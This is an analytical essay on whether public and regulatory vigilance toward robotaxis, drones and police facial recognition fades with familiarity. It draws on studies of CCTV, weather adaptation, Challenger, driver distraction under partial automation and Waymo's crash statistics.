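# How fast public and regulatory vigilance fades once autonomous systems become familiar

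## What vigilance is and how its decline can be measured

Normalization is the process by which a technology that people once found remarkable comes to seem ordinary. Driverless cars, drones and facial recognition cameras are all at some stage of this process. As they grow familiar, people may stop watching them, and regulators may ask less of the companies and police forces that run them. It is an open question whether this happens, how fast, and whether it would be a failure or a sensible response to experience. The answer matters because oversight in a democracy depends partly on the public. No agency has an inspector on every street, and much of what reaches a regulator or legislature starts with someone who noticed a fault, complained about it or voted with it in mind.

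Some institutions also base their standards partly on public expectations. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims to match its oversight of drones to "society's expectation of safety", according to its *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025). Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan write in *Privacy Nicks* (2024) that American judges and lawmakers similarly look to what people expect when they decide what counts as a privacy violation. Where standards depend on public expectations, they will probably weaken as those expectations fall.

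Vigilance means readiness to notice and act on the faults or abuses of a system. It has three parts. Attention is how much people look at, search for or report on a subject, and researchers measure it by counting news stories, page views or comments filed with an agency. Concern is how worried or distrustful people say they are in surveys. Oversight is the work of institutions, which issue permits, require reports, inspect, investigate and sometimes shut a system down.

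Attention, concern and oversight can change independently, so measuring only one of them can mislead. A commuter who passes a police camera on a lamppost every morning may not have thought about it for months, yet still distrust it as much as ever and say so to a pollster. Meanwhile, the rules on its use may be strict and getting stricter. Under plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the British government would create an independent watchdog for police use of such tools.

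Hartzog and his co-authors make a related distinction between two kinds of normalization. "Unexceptional habituation" is a loss of attention, in which people find a surveillance system so commonplace that they no longer think about it. "Favorably disposed normalization" is a loss of concern, in which routine exposure leads people to approve of the system. The evidence for the second kind is thinner, and Hartzog and his co-authors acknowledge that questions remain about whether it exists and how widespread it is. They also warn against reading too much into apparent indifference, since a person who believes she has no say over cameras may reasonably stop worrying about them without liking them any better.

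"Normalization" is also used in two other senses, which are distinct from the one here. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" is a narrower term for an organization's gradual acceptance of warning signs because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The FAA's proposed drone rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, uses the word in an administrative sense, for replacing case-by-case permission with a standing rule.

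### The three technologies

The usual vocabulary for automated cars comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and "must constantly supervise", even with feet off the pedals, according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Level 4 the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a particular district, and nobody inside has to watch the road. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. A driver's inattention does not raise the level. In SAE's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control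 who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

An ordinary owner runs a Level 2 system, and the owner's watchfulness is part of the safety design. A robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with no human driver, is a Level 4 service run by a company. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Unlike passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not chosen to be around the cars, and they encounter them whether or not anyone is inside. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry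 no passenger (Hubbard, 2026).

Under current US rules for small drones, a pilot must keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. A proposed rule, known as Part 108, would permit routine flights beyond that range. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the statutory deadline. Many of the drones the FAA expects to fly under the rule do not need constant input from a pilot, and separate automated services would help keep them apart. The operating company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible for safety. *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a staff made up of an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation and flight coordinators who monitor individual flights, without the traditional airman certificate.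 The people exposed are those underneath and the pilots of small crewed aircraft, some of whom would have to give way to drones if they do not broadcast their position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in its *APA Comments* (2025) that a person under a drone cannot tell whether a government, a company or a hobbyist is flying it, or what it records.

Street cameras are much older than either, but for most of their history they only recorded. Police in Cambridge, England, now use software that turns each passer-by's face into a numerical template and compares it with a watchlist, according to McMillan's *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (2026). If the software finds a possible match, an officer looks at the images and decides whether to approach. In two six-hour operations in Peterborough, police scanned 56,534 faces and the software raised ten alerts,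 nine of them correct. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed police cameras on lampposts during a six-month trial in the London borough of Croydon, and that officers made 173 arrests. That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people, so nearly everyone exposed is someone the police are not looking for. Cameras are also prone to function creep, the addition of new uses to a system that people accepted for an older one, because a software update can add a use with no visible change on the street.

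### Half-lives

One way to put a number on fading vigilance is the half-life: the time in which a quantity falls to half its starting value. If a measure goes from *start* to *end* over a time *t*, and shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of that time, then its half-life *h* is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(start/end)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose, to invent a case, that a city's newspapers print 40 stories about robotaxis in one month and 10 in the same month a year later. The ratio is 4, and ln 4 is twice ln 2, so the half-life is twelve months divided by two, or six months: 40 stories, then 20, then 10. If the count had risen, the logarithm would be negative and there would be no half-life to report.

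Researchers already use half-lives to measure how public attention to disasters fades. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) fits two half-lives to the volume of online posts about each storm, one for people who lose interest quickly and one for people who stay interested longer. The shorter half-life averages 1.3 days for hashtags, and the longer one is measured in weeks for some storms, including Hurricane Sandy.

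The need for two numbers points to a weakness of the formula, which is that real curves tend to level off. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, tracked daily page views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after nearly 9,000 events, mostly deaths of well-known people but also earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They modelled views on day *t* after the peak, as a share of the peak, as

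S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

The first term is a rapid exponential fall and the second a slow tail. With β at about 0.4, its typical value, the rapid part has a half-life of about 1.7 days. The slow term dominates after 10 or 11 days. Without it, an article with 100,000 views at its peak would get fewer than one a day a month later. The tail has no fixed half-life. With α at about 0.3, views halve only when the elapsed time grows tenfold, so views on day 200 are about half those on day 20. These figures concern single shocking events. A technology that spreads over years might follow a different curve, so the 1.7-day half-life is not a reliable estimate for robotaxis.

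Levelling off can distort the half-life even in the invented example. If the city's papers always run about eight robotaxi stories a month, only the coverage above that level can fade. That part falls from 32 stories a month to 2, which gives a half-life of three months instead of the six calculated earlier from the same data.

The choice of starting point can distort the measurement just as much. If the 40 stories appeared in the month after a crash, and the month before the crash had 10, the formula has measured vigilance returning to its level before the scare. This error is easy to make because surveys and news counts often begin just when a subject becomes alarming, and it always makes the public look more forgetful than it is.

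Changing a survey question can also create an apparent decline in vigilance or hide a real one. "Are you worried about driverless cars?" and "Would you be worried riding in one?" will get different answers from the same people on the same day. Smaller differences in wording matter too. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* prints its question on trust in two wordings, one asking whether the technology would reduce the likelihood of a crash and the other whether a vehicle with it would avoid a crash. Respondents presumably saw only one of them, and a reader comparing the result with another survey would want to know which.

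The formula suits attention best, because attention can be counted, and it is tolerable for concern. Oversight changes in steps, as when a legislature passes a law or an agency suspends a permit, so a smooth curve fitted to it means little. Counting waivers can also mislead. If Part 108 takes effect, operators will no longer have to return to the FAA for each new kind of flight, and the number of individual waivers will presumably drop. Whether that drop reflects a collapse of oversight depends on what the standing rule requires and on whether the FAA has enough inspectors to enforce it. CSIS has doubts about whether it does.

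### Why the rate is hard to establish

Few surveys repeat the same questions year after year. The AAA Foundation has put a consistent set of questions to about 2,000 American drivers annually since 2019, but it mostly compares one year's sample with another's and does not follow individuals. Only 316 drivers answered both near the start and near the end of the period, and the foundation cautions that they may not represent the country. Evidence on surveillance is even more limited. Hartzog and colleagues say that the ideal studies would follow people over time, and that such studies have yet to be done.

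Places that get a technology early are unusual, because companies choose where to launch and the first users volunteer. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access. If a survey found people in San Diego more relaxed about robotaxis than people in a town without them, the difference could come from living with the cars or from what San Diego was already like. Separating the two would require at least measurements from both places before and after the launch.

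Changes in the technology also make attitudes hard to compare over time. The AAA Foundation kept its definitions of the automation levels fixed so that its figures would stay comparable, but the definitions are nearly a decade old, and the Foundation lists this among the study's limitations. Someone asked about Level 4 in 2019 was most likely imagining a prototype, while by 2025 the same words could bring to mind a driverless taxi they had seen blocking a road. Combining the levels would not help, because opinion on Level 2 moved in the opposite direction from opinion on Levels 4 and 5.

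A fall in concern can be complacency or good sense, depending on what happened to the risk over the same years. Even a perfect measurement of the fall would therefore not settle the main dispute, on which there are three competing views.

According to the erosion view, familiarity lowers vigilance even where the risk has not fallen. People and regulators get used to a system, and a year without incidents reassures them more than it should.

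On the learning view, vigilance falls because people learn from experience that the risk is smaller than they feared. If so, the decline is desirable, because worry and inspectors' time are limited and are better used on other dangers.

In the alarm view, attention fades quickly but returns when something goes wrong. This can be enough if news of the failure gets out and somebody then has the power to act on it.

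## The case that familiarity wears vigilance down

The erosion view assumes only that people relax with exposure, which they can do without being foolish or lazy. But exposure is a poor guide to risk. In an invented example, two towns use different delivery drones. One model injures someone once in every 100,000 times it passes over a person, and the other once in every 10,000. After 1,000 passes over each resident, about 99% of people in the first town and 90% in the second will be uninjured. Most people in both towns will have had the same uneventful experience, although the second town faces ten times the danger. If people judge by what has happened to them, both towns will calm down at much the same speed.

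### How street cameras became part of the background

*The Banality of Security* (Goold, Loader and Thumala, 2013) tries to explain why people in England stopped noticing closed-circuit television (CCTV). It calls a good "banal" when people take it for granted, rarely pay attention to it and hardly ever argue about it. A good can be widespread without being banal. Speed cameras, for example, are widespread, but drivers have argued about them from the start.

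Between 2007 and 2009 the researchers interviewed 19 people connected with the security industry and 13 security managers. They also drew on four focus groups and 12 interviews about people's own views of CCTV. Most participants thought the cameras were obviously useful because they record events around the clock. They said cameras should not bother anyone with nothing to hide. Above all, they did not notice the cameras. Participants were generally neither enthusiastic nor hostile, and the researchers suspect that opinion polls push people into expressing views on CCTV they do not hold.

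Several events helped make CCTV cameras seem ordinary. By the early 1990s the Conservative government had tried several crime-prevention schemes with disappointing results, and cameras had become cheap enough for small towns. In 1993 the media repeatedly showed CCTV images of James Bulger, a two-year-old, on the way to his death. The cameras had not prevented the murder, but the images led the public to associate CCTV with catching killers. The government began to hold competitions for local authorities to bid for camera money. Between 1996 and 1999 about £45 million of a £57.5 million crime-prevention budget went to CCTV, and the spending began before the government had evidence that cameras reduced crime.

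Several conditions made opposition to the cameras hard to voice. After the Bulger case, an objector risked sounding like a friend of child murderers. The "nothing to hide" argument made anyone who complained look suspect. Objectors had little law to appeal to, since Britain recognized no freestanding right to privacy and the main restrictions on cameras were in planning law. Britain had no recent history of state repression that would have made warnings about Big Brother believable. The lack of evidence also favoured the cameras, because councils kept installing them while neither ministers nor critics could prove whether they worked.

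Concern can persist without reaching anyone who could act on it. In one of Goold and colleagues' interviews, a young mother said she had found a camera in a supermarket's baby-changing room the day before and disliked it intensely. Asked whether she had felt like saying anything, she said no, it was "just an internal grumble".

This history does not clearly show erosion, though, because the researchers describe the spread of cameras as largely uncontested from the beginning, so strong public vigilance may never have formed. Their interviews come from a single period and cannot show a decline. Their sample also left out groups such as young people, who may feel that the cameras are aimed at them. And the public could still object when it felt targeted. In 2010 residents and the media protested against a counter-terrorism camera scheme in two mostly Muslim suburbs of Birmingham, and the authorities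 took it down.

Goold and colleagues see some good in banality because, they argue, part of feeling secure is not having to think about the arrangements that protect you. But they worry that a system nobody thinks about can expand without anyone debating it.

### From not noticing to approving

Selinger and Rhee (2021) go further in *Normalizing Surveillance*, arguing from moral psychology that widespread surveillance will typically lead people to view it favourably. Their main evidence, as Hartzog and colleagues restate it, comes from experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the psychologist Adam Bear, which found that people decide what is normal by combining how common a thing is with how good it is. Making something more common can therefore make it seem more normal, and things that seem normal tend to feel more acceptable.

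Hartzog and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both think that using Facebook is ethically wrong. One of them also thinks it is normal, so she feels less bad about using it and is less motivated to quit, even though she still believes it is wrong. If surveillance works the same way, surveys could show steady concern for years while people became less and less likely to complain.

The paper adds other possible mechanisms. Repeated exposure can make people like a thing more (the "mere exposure effect"), and people who feel stuck with a service may persuade themselves it is harmless. None of these mechanisms depends on evidence that the risk is small.

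Legal standards that follow public expectations weaken in a kind of ratchet as people get used to intrusions. Hartzog and colleagues describe a cycle in which many small intrusions accustom people to exposure, a large one then meets little resistance, and the small ones resume from the new level. A regulator who asked the public what was reasonable would partly be measuring how earlier deployments had changed people's expectations.

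The psychology is plausible, but applying it to surveillance is largely an inference. The studies that Hartzog and colleagues cite on common behaviour concern environmental messages, including ones in hotels. Speed cameras fit the theory poorly, because decades of exposure have not made drivers like them. Goold and colleagues suggest that this is because speed cameras lead to fines and penalty points, whereas an ordinary street camera usually has no effect that a passer-by would notice. Exposure may increase approval only when people see no harm to themselves.

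### How fast weather stops being remarkable

The best direct measurement of a rate of normalization comes from research on weather rather than autonomous systems. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They collected all 2.18 billion geolocated tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify tweets about the weather, then counted those tweets in each county each week as a measure of how remarkable the weather seemed.

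The method relies on temperatures having changed by different amounts in different places and seasons. For each county and week of the year, the researchers measured how far temperatures in each of the previous 15 years had departed from the 1981–1990 average. This let them test whether the same cold week drew less comment in a county that had recently had several like it. Their model allowed for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and nationwide changes from year to year.

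Repetition made a large difference. In cold weather, a temperature 3°C below the reference drew extra comment when it was new, but none once a county had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Hot, humid weather lost its novelty even faster, though the estimate is less precise. From the cold-weather results Moore and colleagues derived a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal in year *t*:

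B(t) = w₂T(t−2) + w₃T(t−3) + … + w₈T(t−8)

Each T is the temperature in the same week of an earlier year, and the weights w add up to one. Weather from more than eight years ago has no influence on the baseline. If the weights were equal, the baseline would reflect half of a permanent change between four and five years after it began, and all of it after eight. The estimated weights are larger for weather from two to four years back, so the baseline reaches the halfway point somewhat sooner. It adjusts far more slowly than interest in a news event fades, where the rapid phase has a half-life of a day or two, but much faster than generations turn over.

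The researchers applied the formula to climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States warms greatly over the century relative to 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline of what people expect, and 26% of years are cooler than it.

People might have commented less on the weather because they had adapted, by changing their habits or buying air conditioners, until it no longer troubled them. Or their expectations might have changed while the weather went on hurting them just as much.

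To separate the two, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Earlier work had shown that people's posts on all subjects become more negative in extreme temperatures. If people had adapted, this effect should have shrunk with repetition, but the researchers found no sign that it did. People's mood still suffered after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, long after they had stopped remarking on them. Attention had faded while the harm continued, which fits the erosion view, and the researchers could not have seen this from a count of weather tweets alone.

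But mood is only one measure of harm. An air conditioner might save an elderly person's life without making the neighbourhood's tweets more positive. The study also provides little evidence about political concern. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, it does not show that the loss of novelty changed what people think about climate change.

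Weather may also be a poor guide to machines. A spell 3°C colder than the reference is the same size in its sixth year as in its first, whereas a company can make its robotaxis safer or more dangerous with a software update. Everyone in a county feels a cold week, but a wrongful match by a police camera harms one person, and the thousands of others who walked past may never hear of it, so the public's mood can't show the harm in the same way. Most weather tweets are presumably small talk, too, and nobody expects a regulator to act on them. A robotaxi crash is also more like a storm than a run of mild winters, and Moore and colleagues limit their finding to average temperatures and suggest that storms, fires and floods may be harder to get used to.

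### People with a duty to watch

Passers-by have no duty to monitor cameras or the weather. The erosion view would be stronger if vigilance also faded among people whose job is to watch. The best-known example of this is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced the history of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one of them. Vaughan identifies a sequence that then repeated itself over several years:

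1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as erosion.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had risen.
3. They reviewed the evidence, often with new tests and calculations.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded the decision.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

Each safe return made the next review easier to pass. Damage once treated as a departure from the design came to be accepted as within known limits, and engineers later relied on a second ring to hold if the first failed. The day before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised against flying in the unusual cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation. The seal failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

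Vaughan's central point is that managers followed their procedures and did not knowingly break safety rules. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. Engineers studied the O-rings more as the damage accumulated, but their standard for judging it loosened, much as recent winters change people's idea of a cold week. An agency could likewise receive every incident report on time, read them all, and still come to accept more than it would have allowed at the start.

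Her evidence shows how such a drift can happen but not how often, because she chose the case for its disastrous outcome. Organizations that accept an anomaly and turn out to be right attract far less study, and their reviews might look much the same from the inside as the ones she examined.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring how fast vigilance fades among drivers who supervise a Level 2 system. In this joint study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 Boston-area drivers each borrowed one of two 2017 Volvo S90s for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The cars had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Cameras recorded how often the drivers did something that took their hands and eyes away from driving, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the dashboard controls. The results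 cover motorways and similar roads. Software updates during the trial split the drivers into three groups.

| Group | Distracted while driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Manually, weeks 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
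| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first spent less time distracted with the system on than when driving manually, perhaps because its novelty kept them alert. Within a month, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. Group C was highly distracted from the start and barely changed. Its drivers had newer software, used the system far more, and had received training that emphasized its benefits, so the trial cannot show which difference mattered.

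The sharp rises in groups A and B call for caution because they rest on a total of about an hour and a half of assisted driving by 20 people in weeks 3 and 4 (last column). The increase in overall distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

A widely quoted figure from the first ten drivers also needs correcting. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which now carries a notice added after the researchers found errors in their video coding, says that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, Reagan and colleagues instead give 17.4 as the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the same two weeks. Compared with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the odds rose 9.6-fold (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 33),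 and the share of time with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

A longer study, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), followed 30 drivers new to automation for six to eight weeks. By the end, the drivers paid less attention under automation on easy roads. But they also did more side tasks whether or not the automation was on, which suggests that some of the change came from getting used to the car. They were less likely to use the automation when driving was more demanding, so they were at least partly selective about when they relaxed.

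More recent systems track the driver's eyes. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people each made five city drives in a Munich simulator over about two weeks. The system sounded a warning when a driver looked away for five seconds. The share of time drivers spent looking away stayed at around 20%, probably because of the warnings, although single glances seemed to get longer. On the last drive, the system failed silently and headed for a construction barrier. Of the 22 people for whom it had worked on every earlier drive, 19 reacted only after passing the sign that marked the hazard, and two crashed. But nobody faced the failure on a first drive, so the late reactions can't be attributed to familiarity.

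In each drive, the other 23 people met five situations that the system announced it could not handle, and they trusted it less. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that seeing a system's limits restrains people's trust in it. They may be right, but the two groups were in separate studies and their trust differed before the first drive.

Even a clear result about drivers would apply to the public only by analogy. A driver is alone and may have a few seconds to act, so one lapse can be fatal, whereas usually only a few members of the public need to notice a fault. If 1,000 people pass a malfunctioning robotaxi and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain. If familiarity cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the probability of a report is still 63%, but at 0.01% it is under 10%. The public can therefore lose most of its vigilance and still report most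 faults, but after a further loss of the same proportion, most faults go unreported. The calculation also assumes that people can see the fault, and they often can't when the fault is in a camera.

### Whether vigilance falls too far

A decline in vigilance is a failure only if vigilance falls below the level the risk justifies. One reasonable place to set that level is the point at which the burden of more watching would outweigh the harm it prevented. By this standard, some decline is right even when the danger stays the same, because people usually learn the most when they first start watching. Someone who studies the robotaxis at a junction for a week may learn a good deal, but will learn much less in the fiftieth week.

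This weakens the inference from the weather study. Moore and colleagues show that harm continued after attention faded, which most research on the subject cannot show. But they do not show that people protected themselves less once they stopped tweeting, or that a sixth cold winter warranted as much comment as the first.

Level 2 driving has a firmer standard, since the driver must supervise as closely in the fourth week as in the first. The distracted drivers in the Volvo trial fell short of that standard, but how dangerous this was is less clear. The trial measured attention rather than crashes, and Group A ended up about as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it, so the added risk depends on how often the system made mistakes that the driver had to catch. According to IIHS, in every investigation it had seen of a fatal crash involving partial automation, investigators found driver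 disengagement to be a major factor. But those investigations leave out inattentive drivers who did not crash.

A better test of the erosion view would compare systems with good and bad safety records that became familiar over the same years. If vigilance fell equally fast for both, people would be responding to familiarity rather than evidence of safety. None of these studies makes that comparison.

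## The case that falling alarm reflects experience of safety

The learning view depends on people starting out more frightened of a technology than they should be and then getting good evidence of how dangerous it is. If either is missing, they may calm down for the wrong reasons.

### Why new risks seem larger

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarized the research on early fear in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they seemed. Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first, and their ratings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard.

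The public's ratings depended more on how dreaded and how unknown a risk was. People most dread risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. A robotaxi rates high on both qualities because its passengers can't control it and its software is new and invisible. An ordinary car feels familiar and controllable, although American traffic kills nearly 40,000 people a year.

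Misplaced fear can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths over the following year.

Slovic's research supports the learning view only in part. His surveys compared different hazards at one time and did not follow a single technology as it aged. They also suggest that people can fear a familiar risk too little. Experts ranked X-rays seventh for risk, while members of the League of Women Voters ranked them 22nd. Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong, because people also cared about control, fairness and the chance of catastrophe, which a count of annual deaths leaves out.

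### The elevator comparison

Defenders of driverless cars often point out that people once distrusted elevators without operators. NPR's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015) tells the usual version. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but passengers disliked them. In 1945 a strike by New York's elevator operators paralysed the city's tall buildings and gave owners a reason to do without operators. Manufacturers reassured passengers with advertising, emergency telephones and stop buttons, and in time people forgot their earlier fear.

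The outline is right, but fear was only one reason for the delay. Early push-button elevators typically answered one call at a time, which suited a small apartment house but not a busy office tower. Automatic control good enough for large office buildings arrived around 1950, when Otis installed such a system in a Dallas skyscraper. The evidence of passengers' fear is mostly anecdotal, so nobody can calculate how quickly that fear faded.

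Oversight of elevators continued after the public stopped fearing them. American engineers published a national elevator safety code in 1921 and have revised it since, and inspectors still check elevators regularly. Passengers can safely ignore the machinery because other people monitor it. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that the public can relax about autonomous systems than that regulators can.

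### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the learning view comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had about 183 crashes causing any injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. They had three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

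The comparison takes robotaxi crashes from the reports companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers limit the human data to passenger vehicles in the same areas, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They count every crash in which another road user or object touches a Waymo, whoever was at fault. They published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

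People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury figures for human drivers on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Counting crashes in which an airbag inflates takes less guesswork. Waymo makes no adjustment for those and still finds 82% fewer.

The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo says there is too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

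Researchers at IIHS reached a similar result by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They compared the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that met this test with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 81% lower for injury crashes.

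The IIHS result is only partly independent, because it relies on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Some of the gap is probably because IIHS included minor crashes and did not give extra weight to the busier districts where Waymo drives most.

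An outside review of individual crashes also favours the company. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's software seemed to contribute, the car had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

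Altogether, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Unlike private cars, Waymo's often drive empty, which complicates the comparison. If half of their miles carried no passenger, Waymo's rate per mile with a passenger would double but still be about 64% below the human rate.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Crash deaths are too rare for the same confidence. Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have not happened yet. If the chance of an event is *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−np). That falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without the event, one can say with 95% confidence that

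p < 3/n

For 271.3 million miles without a death, the limit would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate for all traffic was about 1.2 in 2024, so that record would barely show that robotaxis were no deadlier than ordinary traffic. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched the rate at the time, 1.09.

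At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars by the end of June 2026. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at a reported 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the figures cover, when a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

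With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the upper limit rises to 2.3 per 100 million miles. The comparable human figure, the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, was roughly 1.9 per 100 million miles in 2022. Waymo's observed rate, about 0.7, is well below that, but the upper limit is above it. Judging by the deaths alone, Waymo's cars could therefore still be in fatal crashes as often as human-driven ones.

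Neither of the two deaths appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Leaving them out would bring the limit back to 1.1, but a fair comparison would then also have to leave out human drivers who were not to blame, which would lower the human figure too.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to publish a separate result for deaths. Its better argument is the 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, from an expected 58 to three. Three is a small number, but chance alone would almost never produce a drop that large, and whatever prevents serious injuries probably also prevents many deaths.

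### Software that keeps changing

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Elevator passengers can more safely assume that the machine they ride today is the same as it was yesterday.

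Waymo replies that it tests each new version before release, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. The mileage figures support the second point. The total was 96 million miles in June 2025, so about 65% of the 271.3 million miles came in the following year. An earlier Understanding AI article put the reduction in injury crashes at that time at 80%. The overall figure then rose to 82%, so the newer miles cannot have been much worse than the older ones.

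But a good average can hide a fault that appears only in certain places. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its figures cover only surface streets. People who felt safe on a freeway because of the 82% figure were therefore relying on evidence from other roads. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure. According to Sataua, state regulators said such incidents had continued despite corrections Waymo made after similar ones in May. The company said nobody was hurt and no car crashed.

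### Failures across a whole fleet

A tired driver endangers the people nearby, but a software fault can affect every car that runs the same program. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles, Understanding AI reported.

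If all the cars can fail together, 1,000 cars driving for a day are closer to one trial than to 1,000, so the rule of three is of little help when applied to miles. If a company has run its fleet for 1,000 days without a citywide failure, the chance of one could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per day, or about one a year. Adding cars would not lengthen that record, but it would make a citywide failure worse.

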